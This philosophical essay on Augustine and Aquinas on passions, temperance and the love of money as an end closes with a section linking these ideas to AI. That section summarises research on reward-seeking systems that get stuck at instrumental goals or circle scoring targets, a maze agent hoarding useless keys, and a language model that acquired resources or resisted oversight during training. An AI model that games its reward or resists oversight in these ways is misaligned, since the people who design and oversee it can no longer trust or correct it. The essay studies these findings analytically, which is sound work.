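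### Why the best people still have passions

The Stoics held that a wise man has no passions, and the Peripatetics, Aristotle's followers, held that he has moderate ones. Aquinas thinks they disagreed mostly about words. The Stoics did not distinguish the sensory appetite from the will, and they used "passion" only for emotions that go beyond reason. Aquinas agrees that a virtuous man does not consent to such passions. He also agrees with some Stoics that a frightening sight may startle a wise man before he can think. The Peripatetics used "passion" for every movement of the sensory appetite, and Aquinas thinks these movements can follow reason.

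Aquinas's discussion of sorrow in question 59, *Moral virtue in relation to the passions*, shows that he and the Stoics disagree about what is worth caring about, so redefining "passion" would not settle their quarrel. Like Augustine, he rejects the Stoic view that a wise man has no cause for sorrow. Human beings have bodies, so whatever keeps them alive is a good for them, though not the highest good, and a wise man who loses it has reason to be sad. A good man may also regret his own past sins and grieve over other people's.

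Aquinas also argues that virtue should include the passions because human good, which starts from reason, is more complete the more of a person it reaches. It is better to want to do good and do it than only to want to. He thinks it is better still to do it with feeling, because virtue is incomplete without the sensory appetite, just as it is incomplete without action.

Even justice, which concerns what people do to each other and not what they feel, can give rise to passion. A man can pay a debt without any passion, but if he is just, he is glad in his will to have paid it, and if he is very just, the gladness overflows into his feelings. Aquinas concludes that "the more perfect a virtue is, the more does it cause passion". He does not extend this to God and the angels, who have no sensory appetite to bring into order.

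Aquinas observes that the strength of a passion depends on the person as well as on its cause, and that some people react violently to small things. Ranking people's virtue by how much they feel would therefore be a mistake. A placid woman who is quietly pleased at a friend's recovery may have as good a will as an excitable man who weeps with joy.

### Four men at supper

Aquinas distinguishes four characters by how they respond to pleasure, mainly bodily pleasure. He takes much of this scheme from Aristotle. *Of Continence* explains that people's strongest natural desires are for the things that keep them and their species alive, such as food and sex.

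Imagine four watchmen eating supper before a night on the city wall. Each has had enough, and any more food will make him drowsy. Then the cook brings in a honey cake.

The temperate man does not want the cake now and goes off to work without a struggle, though he enjoyed his supper and might gladly eat the cake another night. In *Of The Vices Opposed To Temperance*, Aquinas says that nobody can live by reason while abstaining from every pleasure, because people need their bodies to think, and what sustains the body is pleasant.

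A temperate man and a self-controlled man both leave a cake on the table, and the cook cannot tell them apart. But the self-controlled man badly wants the cake and tells himself that he must not have it. According to Aquinas (text online at CCEL), the temperate man's appetite is "tamed by reason", while the self-controlled man's still fights against reason. Aquinas therefore ranks self-control below temperance, and in question 58 he says that self-control falls short of being a virtue.

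This can seem unfair, since the self-controlled man tried harder. Chua (2024), in *Aquinas on Temperance*, discusses the objection that Aquinas gives too little credit for effort and thinks it can be answered. One possible answer is that admiring what someone does is different from admiring the state he is in. People rightly admire a man for walking home on a broken leg, but they don't think the leg is in better condition because of it. The self-controlled man also has to resist temptation again every night, and he may still be thinking about the cake while he is on the wall. The temperate man may have made the same effort years ago.

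The weak-willed man eats the cake although he has, or could easily have had, the right opinion about it. In question 156, *Incontinence*, Aquinas describes two ways this happens. An impetuous man takes a slice before he has thought at all, while a weak one thinks it over, decides against it and then eats it anyway. Aquinas insists that the desire did not force either of them, because a man who can still reason can still resist. Each is sorry once the desire has passed. His only mistake was thinking that he had to have this cake now, and he still believed throughout that a watchman should stay awake.

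The intemperate man chooses to eat the cake and is glad he did, though he may not have wanted it much. Aristotle, whom Aquinas quotes, asked what such a man would have done if he had felt a strong desire. The intemperate man is mistaken about the end itself, since he thinks it good to follow his desires without restraint.

Aquinas considers the intemperate man worse than the weak-willed man because his ignorance lasts, like a chronic disease, while the weak-willed man's comes and goes like a fever. Aquinas also thinks the intemperate man is harder to cure, even though someone could explain his mistake to him, whereas the weak-willed man already knows better. The intemperate man is wrong about the end, which is a first principle in practical matters, and it is hard to reason with anyone who is wrong about first principles. He also acts from habit, which is harder to get rid of than a passing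 desire.

Of the four, only the intemperate man has settled on enjoying what he ought to use. The weak-willed man treats the pleasure of eating as his end for a few minutes, then returns to his real one. Augustine in Milan does not exactly fit either description, because his judgment was sound, like the weak-willed man's, but habit held him back, as it does the intemperate man. Aquinas might have called him a weak-willed man whose desires came back very often. Still, his case suggests that a bad habit can outlast the mistaken beliefs that went with it.

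### What a person takes pleasure in

Neither conduct nor craving is enough to show what a person is like, because the temperate man and the self-controlled man act alike, and the self-controlled man and the weak-willed man feel much the same craving. In question 34, *The goodness and malice of pleasures*, Aquinas says that people are good or bad chiefly according to the pleasure of their will. A will is good or bad mainly because of its end, and pleasure is the will's rest in that end. A good man therefore takes pleasure in good deeds and a bad man in bad ones.

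Aquinas measures a person's goodness by whether his will takes pleasure in things in accordance with reason. The pleasures of the senses can't be the measure, because cake tastes as sweet to a bad man as to a good one. By Aquinas's measure, the self-controlled man is closer to the temperate man than to the weak-willed one, since he is glad in his will that he refused the cake, even if part of him still wants it. But Aquinas says only that people are "chiefly" good by this measure, which leaves room for the self-controlled man to lack something.

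Aquinas supports the argument with a line from Augustine, who says that the pleasure people hope to reach is the end of all their care. Aquinas also quotes Aristotle as calling pleasure the "architect" end by which we judge things good or bad. According to a translator's note, Aquinas misread the Latin version, and Aristotle called the political philosopher the architect of the end, but the argument does not need this quotation.

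A more serious worry is that the measure is circular. If a pleasure is good because it comes from a good deed, we cannot use pleasure to find out which deeds are good. Aquinas accepts that the goodness of the deed comes first in one way, but replies that a deed is not perfectly good unless the person also takes pleasure in its goodness. His measure is therefore more useful for judging people than for deciding what to do. For example, a man cannot find out whether he owes a debt by asking whether he would enjoy paying it.

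### Do trained passions wait for orders?

It is harder to say exactly how the temperate watchman's appetite has changed. Training may have given it good desires that now arise by themselves, or may merely have made it obedient, so that it moves only when his reason commands it. Scholars, including Butera (2006) in *On Reason's Control of the Passions in Aquinas's Theory of Temperance*, have examined in detail how far reason controls a temperate person's passions. Chua counts reason's "despotic" control of the passions among the key features of Aquinas's temperance. The word is surprising because Aquinas compares the passions to free citizens, though perfectly loyal citizens might obey as promptly as slaves.

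Several passages support the view that virtue consists in the passions obeying reason. Aquinas says that a virtuous movement begins in reason and ends in the appetite, whereas a mere passion begins in the appetite. He also says that virtue makes the lower powers carry out reason's commands, and he compares these powers to a craftsman's tool, which has no desires of its own.

Other passages suggest that good desires arise by themselves. Aquinas says that custom becomes second nature and produces an inclination much like a natural one, and natural inclinations arise without being commanded. Miner's reading of the passions also supports this view. He stresses that they are not acts of will and that each contributes in its own way to a creature's flourishing. He quotes a passage in which Aquinas explains that some writers thought *amor*, which can be a passion, more divine than *dilectio*, which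 involves a choice, because God can draw a person to himself through *amor* better than the person's own reason could lead him there.

The difference matters most when there is no time to think. Suppose a child runs in front of a cart, and a woman is alarmed and pulls him back before she has considered anything. It is hard to believe that her alarm makes the rescue less good, as it would if a passion were virtuous only when reason had just commanded it. Her alarm may still depend on her reason, because she decided long ago that children are worth protecting, and this belief now affects how she sees a child in the road. Similarly, the doctor picks herbs for the sake of health without thinking about health. On this reading, reason comes first because it has already shaped the appetite, even if it does not prompt each passion anew. This seems the best way to understand a "habitual conformity"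 to reason, though it means that Aquinas cannot treat every passion that comes before deliberation as one that comes before judgment.

### Practice and grace

Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that people acquire such dispositions by practice. In question 156, he says that the intemperate man's settled choice comes from custom. He also says that warnings and correction can get a weak-willed man to begin resisting his desires, which then weaken. So the self-controlled watchman who keeps leaving the cake on the table may eventually stop wanting it.

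Aquinas thinks that the weak-willed man needs grace, an inward help from God that quenches his desire, as well as effort and good advice. This raises the question of how anyone can blame him for failing at something he cannot do alone. Aquinas replies with Aristotle's remark that what we can do through a friend, we in a way do ourselves, though this assumes that the friend is willing to help.

Aquinas calls faith, hope and charity "superhuman virtues" in question 58, because people have them by sharing in God's grace. Here he is closer to Augustine, who regarded virtue as God's gift, than to Aristotle. *The Moral Virtues*, a handbook chapter on his thought, explains that prudence too has an acquired form and an infused one, which comes from God. People use both to find a middle way between extremes, but the middle they find through acquired prudence is subordinate to the one they find through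 infused prudence. This may be why a person can rightly eat less than good sense alone would suggest. Aquinas says that the prophet Daniel gave up bodily pleasures to prepare himself for contemplation, not because he thought them evil.

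## Why do money, power and honour so easily become ends?

The intemperate watchman makes a pleasure his end, and his attraction to it is easy to understand, because cake tastes good even to someone who has forgotten why he eats. Money gives no such direct pleasure, honour consists in what other people think and do, and power is only an ability to do something else. Yet many people spend their lives pursuing these things without asking what they want them for. Aquinas explains why none of them can be the last end and why people so readily treat them as if they were.

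### Why none of them can be the last end

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas follows Aristotle in dividing wealth into two kinds. Natural wealth, such as food, clothing and houses, meets people's natural needs. Artificial wealth is money, which people invented to make exchange easier and to measure prices. People want money in order to get natural wealth, and natural wealth in order to live, so money is even further from being a last end than natural wealth is.

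Honour has a different defect. It is a sign of some excellence a person already has, so the excellence must matter more than the honour. Aquinas thinks this is why people especially want the wise to honour them, since a wise person's opinion gives them reason to believe they are excellent. Fame is even less reliable because it can rest on false reports. Aquinas quotes the early sixth-century Roman philosopher Boethius, who said that people who become famous this way must blush at their own praise.

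Power is a starting point for action, whereas an end is what the action is for. A ruler can also use power well or badly, so happiness could at most consist in using it well.

Aquinas adds four reasons that apply to all these goods: bad people can have them, a person can have any of them and still lack wisdom or health, they sometimes harm their owner, and they depend mostly on luck.

These reasons show that none of these goods is complete, but someone might still want one of them for its own sake in a more modest way. The case against wanting money like this is the strongest, because a coin has no value apart from what it buys. The case against honour is less clear, since a pianist may value her old teacher's praise as part of their friendship as well as for what she learns from it about her playing.

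### Why money attracts so strongly

In *One Sin as a Cause of Another Sin*, a later question of the *Summa*, Aquinas considers Paul's claim that the love of money is the root of all evils. Aquinas thinks Paul meant money specifically, though some readers took him to mean any disordered desire for passing things. A root feeds the whole tree, and money likewise enables people to do whatever other wrong they have in mind. A glutton can use it to buy dinners, and an ambitious man can use it to buy votes.

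Aquinas then considers the objection that greed cannot be the root of sins, because people want riches for the sake of something else, and the desire for that other thing must come first. He replies that the desire for money can be the root of sins even if money is nobody's last end. Money attracts people because it is useful for every temporal end, and a universal good is more desirable than any particular one. He claims only that other sins usually arise from greed, and accepts that ambition or gluttony can also make a man greedy.

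A greedy man, then, may still be using money, since he wants too much of it but wants it for what it might buy. In New Advent's *The vices opposed to liberality, and in the first place, of covetousness*, Aquinas explains how someone could come to rest in money itself. Happiness has to be self-sufficient, or it would leave people wanting more. Money seems to provide this because it can buy anything for sale and so "contains, in a way, all things virtually". Aquinas concludes that money has a certain likeness to happiness.

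The likeness is greatest before a person spends anything. A man with a full purse can think of buying a house or a ship, but once he buys the house he can no longer afford the ship. Aquinas does not make this point, but it may help explain why misers hate to part with money even for things they want.

Aquinas says that the greedy man takes pleasure in thinking of himself as an owner of riches, and for this reason he classes greed as a spiritual sin rather than a sin of the flesh. A person can therefore enjoy money even though it gives no pleasure to the senses.

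Honour and power resemble happiness in other ways. Aquinas says that happiness includes excellence, sufficiency and pleasure. People seek excellence through pride and vainglory, sufficiency through greed, and pleasure through gluttony and lust. On this account, people with these vices mistake part of happiness for the whole. Aquinas also considers the argument that rulers must be happy because they are the people most like God. He answers that God's power is the same as his goodness, but a human ruler can have power without being good.

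Aquinas's claim about usefulness has some bearing on a study by Spiller and Ariely (2020), *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...*. A person who reasoned well would value a gift card by the best thing he could buy with it, so extra uses could raise its value but never lower it. The study included two experiments with 2,205 participants in all, one about shopping categories at a large store and the other about gift cards that several shops accepted. People put a lower value on a card or credit when it also covered things they liked less, but the researchers found no such effect when participants had stated their preferences beforehand.

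So money does not become more attractive with every new use. This is compatible with Aquinas, because he compares money with the particular goods it buys, not with less versatile money. Spiller and Ariely suggest that people judge a medium of exchange as an item in its own right, without working out what they would do with it. If so, even people with no love of money partly lose sight of the end when they judge the value of the means.

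### An end has no limit

In *Concupiscence*, Aquinas argues that natural desires are limited. Nobody wants an infinite amount of food at once, even though they will be hungry again tomorrow. Desires that depend on thought can be unlimited, because however rich a man is, he can imagine being richer. Elsewhere Aquinas adds that people who obtain temporal goods find out how little they satisfy, and so begin to look for others.

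He takes another explanation from Aristotle's *Politics*, and it applies directly to using and enjoying. People want an end without limit, but they want a means only as far as the end requires. A doctor tries to make a patient as healthy as possible, but gives only as much medicine as the patient's health requires. Likewise, someone who wants riches in order to live wants only enough to live on, while someone who makes riches his end wants as much as possible.

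In an invented example, two weavers, Ruth and Simon, each earn ten coins a week and need 100 coins to keep a household for the year. Ruth uses coins to keep her household, while Simon enjoys them for their own sake.

For the first ten weeks, Ruth and Simon behave the same way. They work the same hours, turn down the same luxuries and look equally hard for a coin that rolls under the loom. Each coin adds to the value of Ruth's savings until she has 100, after which more coins are worth nothing to her. Simon values every coin as much as any other, however many he has. In the eleventh week, she goes home early and he keeps weaving.

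Now suppose that in the sixth week, when each has 60 coins, the bakers and landlords stop taking coins and accept only grain. Ruth no longer has any use for her coins, so she starts weaving for grain. Simon loves the coins themselves, so he still wants more. He too will weave for some grain because he has to eat, but he now eats and keeps up his household so that he can go on collecting the coins that were supposed to support it.

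Aristotle thought people confuse the two ways of getting wealth because both use the same instrument. Ruth and Simon's first weeks fit this explanation well. Simon may have begun exactly as Ruth did, and he may not have noticed his purpose change because nothing in his work had to change with it.

The rule is less useful for judging real people, because "enough" is rarely a fixed number. Ruth might save another 50 coins in case she falls ill. Aquinas says that people may seek the riches they need to live in keeping with their condition of life. This allows for differences between people, but it also lets Simon excuse his desire for a carriage by deciding that a man of his standing needs one.

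It is also doubtful that people want every end without limit. A woman may want to see the sea once, for its own sake, and then be content. Conversely, someone may want a means without limit because more of it would always serve the end. The founder of a hospital who hopes to cure as many people as she can will never have too much money, but she does not love money for itself. She spends it, and would lose interest in it if it could no longer pay for doctors. Whether someone still wants coins that no longer buy bread is therefore better evidence that he loves money as an end than whether he wants a hundred-and-first coin.

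Aquinas has another reason to object to Simon's extra coins. He thinks one man cannot have too much without someone else having too little, because two people cannot own the same goods at once. This is true of grain in a famine but less true of weaving, since Simon's long hours give the town more cloth. Aquinas would still say that Simon wrongs himself by loving riches immoderately, even if he takes nothing from anyone.

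### Experiments with points and chocolates

The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have studied people who pursue a means further than seems sensible. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. It has no value in itself. Money and loyalty points are examples.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises one of the experiments. Students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. Other students chose between earning 60 points in six minutes and 100 points in seven. They knew that 50 to 99 points could be exchanged for the vanilla and 100 points for the pistachio. The points changed nothing about the work or the ice cream, but more than half of these students chose the longer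 task and took the pistachio.

Hsee and colleagues attribute such choices to three illusions. A medium can make an option look better than it is, as when one option earns 100 points and another earns 60. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, because a person may be sure of getting points but not of what they will bring. It can also hide diminishing returns, because points may rise steadily with effort while each additional point brings less benefit.

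The students who chose 100 points weren't necessarily enjoying points in Augustine's sense. They traded them for ice cream at the first opportunity, which a miser would not have done. They seem to have judged the value of the reward by the number of points, which was a poor guide. Someone could make this mistake about a means without loving the means at all.

Later work suggests that points do not affect everyone equally. In *Means versus Ends*, Hsieh (2013) said it was unclear how robust the effect was and ran three more experiments. People who believed that things can change relied more on reward points than people who believed that things are fixed. Hsieh attributes this to the first group paying more attention to the process and the second to the outcome. The pattern reversed when an experiment contradicted what participants believed, so how strongly points influence someone may depend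 on the situation as well as on the person's character.

Hsee's 2013 study of "overearning" is closer to the story of Ruth and Simon. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood. Some had to press 20 times for each chocolate and others 120 times. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home.

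The participants on the better rate earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. Those on the worse rate earned 2.5. These averages imply roughly 210 presses for the first group and 300 for the second, so the first group worked less, but could have cut its work much further given its sixfold advantage. Hsee calls this mindless accumulation. People kept pressing until they were tired of it, instead of deciding how many chocolates they wanted and stopping there.

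In a second experiment, the reward was jokes on a screen, and participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they had earned. The ideal number was about 6.6, because with more, the jokes went by too fast to be funny. Participants who simply started work earned 11.3. Those whom the researchers first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9, and said at the end that they were happier.

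This result makes it unlikely that most participants loved earning for its own sake. If Simon thought about how many coins he wanted, he would answer that he wanted more. The participants cut back when someone reminded them of the end, which suggests they had lost sight of it without coming to love anything else instead. They differ from Augustine's traveller, who forgets home because he delights in the road.

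The psychologist Andy Lattal rejects Hsee's interpretation in *Overearning*, a post on the blog of the consultancy Aubrey Daniels. He argues that people do more of whatever is reinforced, so something in the task must have rewarded the extra pressing, and the researchers did not identify it. He thinks the reward may have been persistence or the accumulation itself, and that the only safe conclusion is that students earned more chocolates than they ate. He also distrusts people's ratings of their own happiness.

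Lattal is right that the experiment did not identify what kept people pressing. But psychologists call anything that makes a behaviour more frequent a reinforcer, whether or not anyone enjoys it. The chocolates may have kept participants working even if they enjoyed neither the work nor the chocolates they piled up. Hsee is cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory, where people have good reasons to earn more than they can use today, and says only that they may apply to ordinary work.

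The best evidence of delight comes from a simpler case, a video game. *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018) reports that players are happier, and keener to continue, when their score climbs faster and faster than when it climbs at a steady rate, even if the score earns them nothing. They enjoy the score in the loose sense of question 30, where enjoying means taking pleasure in a thing. They probably don't enjoy it in the stricter sense of *On Christian Doctrine*, since they are unlikely to cling to the score and look for a happy life in it. Their pleasure is also hardly rest, because it depends on the score rising ever faster.

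These experiments show that people can pursue a means well past the point where it helps them, and that greed is not the only explanation. None of them lasted long enough to test Augustine's claim that indulgence becomes habit and habit becomes necessity.

### Mill and Allport

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed that people come to love money for itself, but he didn't think this was always a fault. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he tries to prove that happiness is the only thing people want as an end. An obvious objection is that some people want virtue for its own sake. Mill accepts that they do, and uses the example of money to explain how this can happen.

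Mill says money is originally no more desirable than any heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it so closely with the things they want that many come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it may then be stronger than their desire to spend it, and may keep growing while their other desires fade. For these people, he says, money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it. He gives a similar account of power and fame, though he thinks these also bring some immediate pleasure.

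According to Mill, people come to love virtue in the same way. They first value it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and through association they come to love it for itself. He says that life would be a poor thing if people could not come to enjoy what they once wanted only as a means, because these acquired pleasures last longer than the ones they start with.

Mill, like Aquinas, traces the strength of the love of money to the number of things money can obtain. This is a better explanation than association alone, which would predict that patients often come to love their medicine for its own sake. A medicine is used for one need and then put away, whereas people think of money whenever they want anything that is for sale.

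The American psychologist Gordon Allport described the same kind of change in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), but without tying it to pleasure. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it years later, when he is a rich banker. A student who takes a subject because it is compulsory may become absorbed in it for life. Allport said the tie between the old motive and the new one is then only historical, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed.

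Allport's examples also include a miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard. Functional autonomy describes the miser and the sailor equally well, and Allport offers it as psychology, not as a way to judge which of them is better off. It also doesn't fully explain why some means become ends and others don't. The sailor misses the sea but presumably not the ship's biscuits, although he once depended on both.

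### Telling the good cases from the bad

Mill judges these acquired desires by their effect on other people. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to society, while nothing makes him a greater blessing to others than loving virtue for its own sake. Mill therefore wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible. He accepts the other acquired desires as long as they don't do more harm than good to the general happiness.

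Augustine and Aquinas would look first at what a person has come to love. Aquinas holds that virtue has a goodness of its own and can be an intermediate end. A man who is honest at first for the sake of his reputation, and later comes to love honesty, has therefore noticed a goodness that was already there. The same is true of the student who comes to love his compulsory subject. The miser has discovered no such goodness in his coins. If someone asks him what is good about them, he can only mention the pleasure of owning them or things he could buy but does not intend to.

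This is an inference from what Aquinas says about virtue and money, and it does not settle every case. A collector may love old coins for their portraits, which really are part of the coins and may be beautiful. A mayor who took office for the salary may come to enjoy running the town well. Aquinas could say that she loves the good use of power, which he allows to be part of happiness, rather than power itself. One possible test is whether she would be glad to see a successor do the job better.

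A person can love something too much even when it deserves love. As with the third helping at dinner, Aquinas asks how far the person would go for it. He counts greed as a mortal sin only if the person would act against God or his neighbour to get riches. He says greed commonly leads to other faults, including fraud, violence, restless anxiety and hardness towards the poor. Most of these harm other people, so Mill could use much of the same evidence.

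Mill and Aquinas would disagree about a miser who harms nobody. Suppose Simon has no family and no needy neighbours. He pays his debts, eats enough, and spends his evenings happily counting his coins. Mill has little reason to object, except perhaps that Simon could have learned to enjoy something better. Aquinas thinks Simon's affections are still out of order, because external goods are the lowest human goods and it is more shameful to be subject to a lower good than to a higher one. Someone who doesn't accept this ranking could still pity Simon for loving money so much when there is so little in it to love. But Simon would not agree that anything was missing, and Mill's theory gives little ground for telling him he is wrong.

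## What has been made of these ideas for artificial agents?

Simon kept collecting coins after he could no longer buy bread with them. Computer programs can do much the same, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied how this happens, mostly without reference to Augustine or Aquinas. The few philosophers and theologians who have applied the older tradition to AI have focused more on other questions, such as whether a machine could have virtues.

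### A system that stays at the means

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. A system tries actions, a reward function scores each situation it reaches, and the training procedure makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. The *reward* of a situation is the score for being there, while its *value* depends on how much reward the system can expect from there on. For someone with toothache, a dentist's waiting room has a low reward and a high value.

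If a reward function gives points for a means because of the end it leads to, a system can collect those points without ever reaching the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. The paper cites neither Augustine nor Aquinas, but its subject is very close to Augustine's definition of vice.

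Their example has three situations. In the "common state" the system earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an "instrumental goal", where it loses one point and can either stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches a "terminal goal" worth a large number of points, M, and then returns to the common state.

Suppose that M is 100 and ε is 1/100. In every 102 steps, a system that always moves on spends on average about 100 in the common state and one at each of the two goals, so it earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give 5 points for the instrumental goal, a twentieth of M, when they should take away a point. Under the mistaken score, moving on earns about 1.03 points a step and staying earns 5, so a system that maximises the score will stay at the instrumental goal forever. Under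 the true reward, it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any score above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal would keep it there.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a number β, between 0 and 1. Apart from changes of scale, the mistaken reward equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. They prove that however small β is, the system will stay at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the extended version, posted the year before, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example with 100 points, a mixture of 97 per cent reward and 3 per cent value is enough to keep the system there.

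The loss is severe when the system can rarely visit the situations with the highest reward, and can often visit one that has a high value but a reward well below average. The first condition does not hold for Augustine's traveller, because he can stay home once he gets there. If home were worth 100 points a day for ever and the carriage 5, anyone who added correctly would choose home. A slight error about the carriage therefore cannot explain why he dawdles, unless he also loses sight of home, as Augustine says he does.

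Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this one example, and they think their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases. But they give reasons to expect the same trouble elsewhere. Designers often reward a means deliberately, because points along the way help a system learn faster. In one boat-racing game, a system earned points for hitting targets on the course and learned to circle round the same targets without finishing the lap. In 1999, however, Andrew Ng and others found a way to award such points without changing which behaviour scores best. Biologists similarly explain the human desire for food and play as a help towards survival and reproduction, much as Aquinas explained the pleasure of eating.

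A reward function learned from people's choices can also reward a means as if it were an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. A common training method shows people pairs of short sequences of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare only single steps, the method will learn value instead of reward.

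In one experiment, a system with a learned reward function played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients start treatment by resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. A system that earned points for these short successes might have patients repeat them endlessly, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no more points.

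In these cases the system does what its reward function favours, and the designers, or the people whose choices supplied the data, have mistaken a means for an end. This differs from the case of Augustine's traveller, who had himself wanted to go home.

### Keys and chests

A system can also come to pursue a means as an end when its reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to collect keys in a maze and open chests with them. It earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a system that picked up every key it could find did well. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even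 tried to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the system learned to collect keys partly because finding a key happens more often than opening a chest. The habit did no harm while keys were scarce. Like Simon's love of coins, it showed only when there were more keys than were needed to open the chests.

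Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested remedies in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They added some mazes with ten keys and three chests to a training set in which most had three keys and ten chests. Ordinary training still produced the fault until about a tenth of the mazes were of the new kind. They also tried methods that seek out the mazes where a system falls furthest short of the best possible score. One of these methods worked very well when given the best score for each maze, but in the key game it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score. Augustine's tests of loss and abstinence likewise separate a means from its end to see which one a person follows.

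### Ends from outside

Fourie (2025, since revised), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, asks what kind of thing an instrumental goal is. He draws on Aristotle, not on Augustine or Aquinas. An oak grows by a principle within it, but a bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, because nothing in wood tends towards being a place to sleep. Fourie thinks AI systems are artefacts like the bed, though far more complex.

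An artefact's purpose makes some things necessary for it, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly level. In the same way, a system with a long task and few resources may have to acquire more, even if nobody told it to. Fourie adds that other instrumental goals arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw, much as the man in Aristotle's example goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for instance by reducing how far ahead a system plans, because they cannot eliminate them like bugs in a program.

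Hypothetical necessity explains using better than it explains enjoying. A system that gathers resources because its task requires them is treating them as a means, even if it gathers a dangerous amount. But no task required the useless keys, so Fourie would have to call that behaviour an accident. The work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that better training can remove some such accidents. A system's ends also come only partly from outside. Its designers are originally responsible for them, but the system in the maze kept collecting keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

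If having an end always produced such goals, one might expect more of them as training went on. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured how often OLMo-3, a language model, showed behaviour such as acquiring resources or resisting oversight during a stage of training that rewards answers a computer can verify. The rate rose from 25.0 per cent to 46.1 per cent in about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. This is compatible with Fourie's account, in which the necessary means depend on the end and the surroundings, and it counts against any simple claim that training for reward makes a system seek power.

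### Virtue in a thin sense

In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) relies on Aquinas throughout. He begins with a deliberately thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that improves the agent. A machine could have virtues in this sense. He imagines a text-correction program that learns through use to handle irregular verbs missing from its dictionary. The program can meet the thin definition even though its designers chose its goal.

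Aquinas himself required more. Moral virtue involves the passions, which Tabaczek thinks only humans and higher animals have. Human beings can discover their last end and freely choose it, whereas engineers give a machine its ends. Tabaczek also follows Aquinas in holding that intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul, which nobody can build out of matter. He would allow a "machine-based" prudence, for example in a system that uses a patient's data to choose a treatment, as long as nobody confuses it with the human virtue.

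The lack of passions cannot settle the matter, because Aquinas thinks that angels love and rejoice without any. Tabaczek discusses only material agents, not angels, so his case depends mostly on the soul, and readers who do not believe in one have less reason to accept it. The thin definition also has a problem, because it would count the maze system's key collecting as a virtue. The system had a stable disposition to collect keys and had become good at it. Anyone who denies that this was a virtue has to say what the system ought to have been good at.

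### How far the comparison goes

Augustine's account of the traveller involves an end the traveller has in mind, a means he directs toward that end, rest or delight, and a standard of right order that does not depend on him. A trained system might share some of these features whether or not it feels anything.

Some evidence suggests that artificial agents can represent where they are going. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square. From its internal activity they reconstructed a rough map, which on average placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The model's moves changed when they altered the activity in every layer of the network at once, but not when they altered a single layer, so it is still unclear whether this map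 guides the model. Representing where a place is also differs from having it as an end, since people can know where a station is without wanting to go there.

Church Life Journal's *The Image and the Idol*, which draws on Augustine, holds that voltages in a machine mean nothing until people interpret them. If so, the machine has no end of its own to represent. The essay mainly warns people that they make an idol of a tool when they let it replace the reality it should help them deal with. Its point about meaning is fair when applied to the map, because Arghal and colleagues chose the labels. But the model reaches the square whether or not anyone interprets its voltages, so something in the machine must respond to where the square is.

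Even then, a system may not have a single end. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues studied, the coin had always been next to a wall at the end of the level. One part of the system estimated the value of situations, and another chose its moves. When the researchers made the wall passable, the first part gave its highest estimates to places just in front of the wall, but the second sent the character straight through it all 114 times.

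The idea of referring a means to an end applies better to artificial agents, because it can show in behaviour. Arghal and colleagues also put a locked door in their model's way, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still fetched the key in 17 per cent of runs. So the model mostly went after the key only when the key helped it reach the goal. Aquinas would not require it to think of the goal at each step, since his doctor need not think of health while gathering herbs, though the doctor did at some point decide to heal someone. Augustine thought that only creatures with reason can use anything, so he would probably have denied that the model was using the key and said that the researchers were using the model.

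Augustine's idea of rest applies to these systems only in the sense of staying put, and his idea of delight does not apply without evidence that they feel something. The system on the ladder went no further, but only as a stone stays at the bottom of a hill. The system in the maze did not even stay put, because it kept looking for more keys. A high score is not evidence of pleasure, since it is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system.

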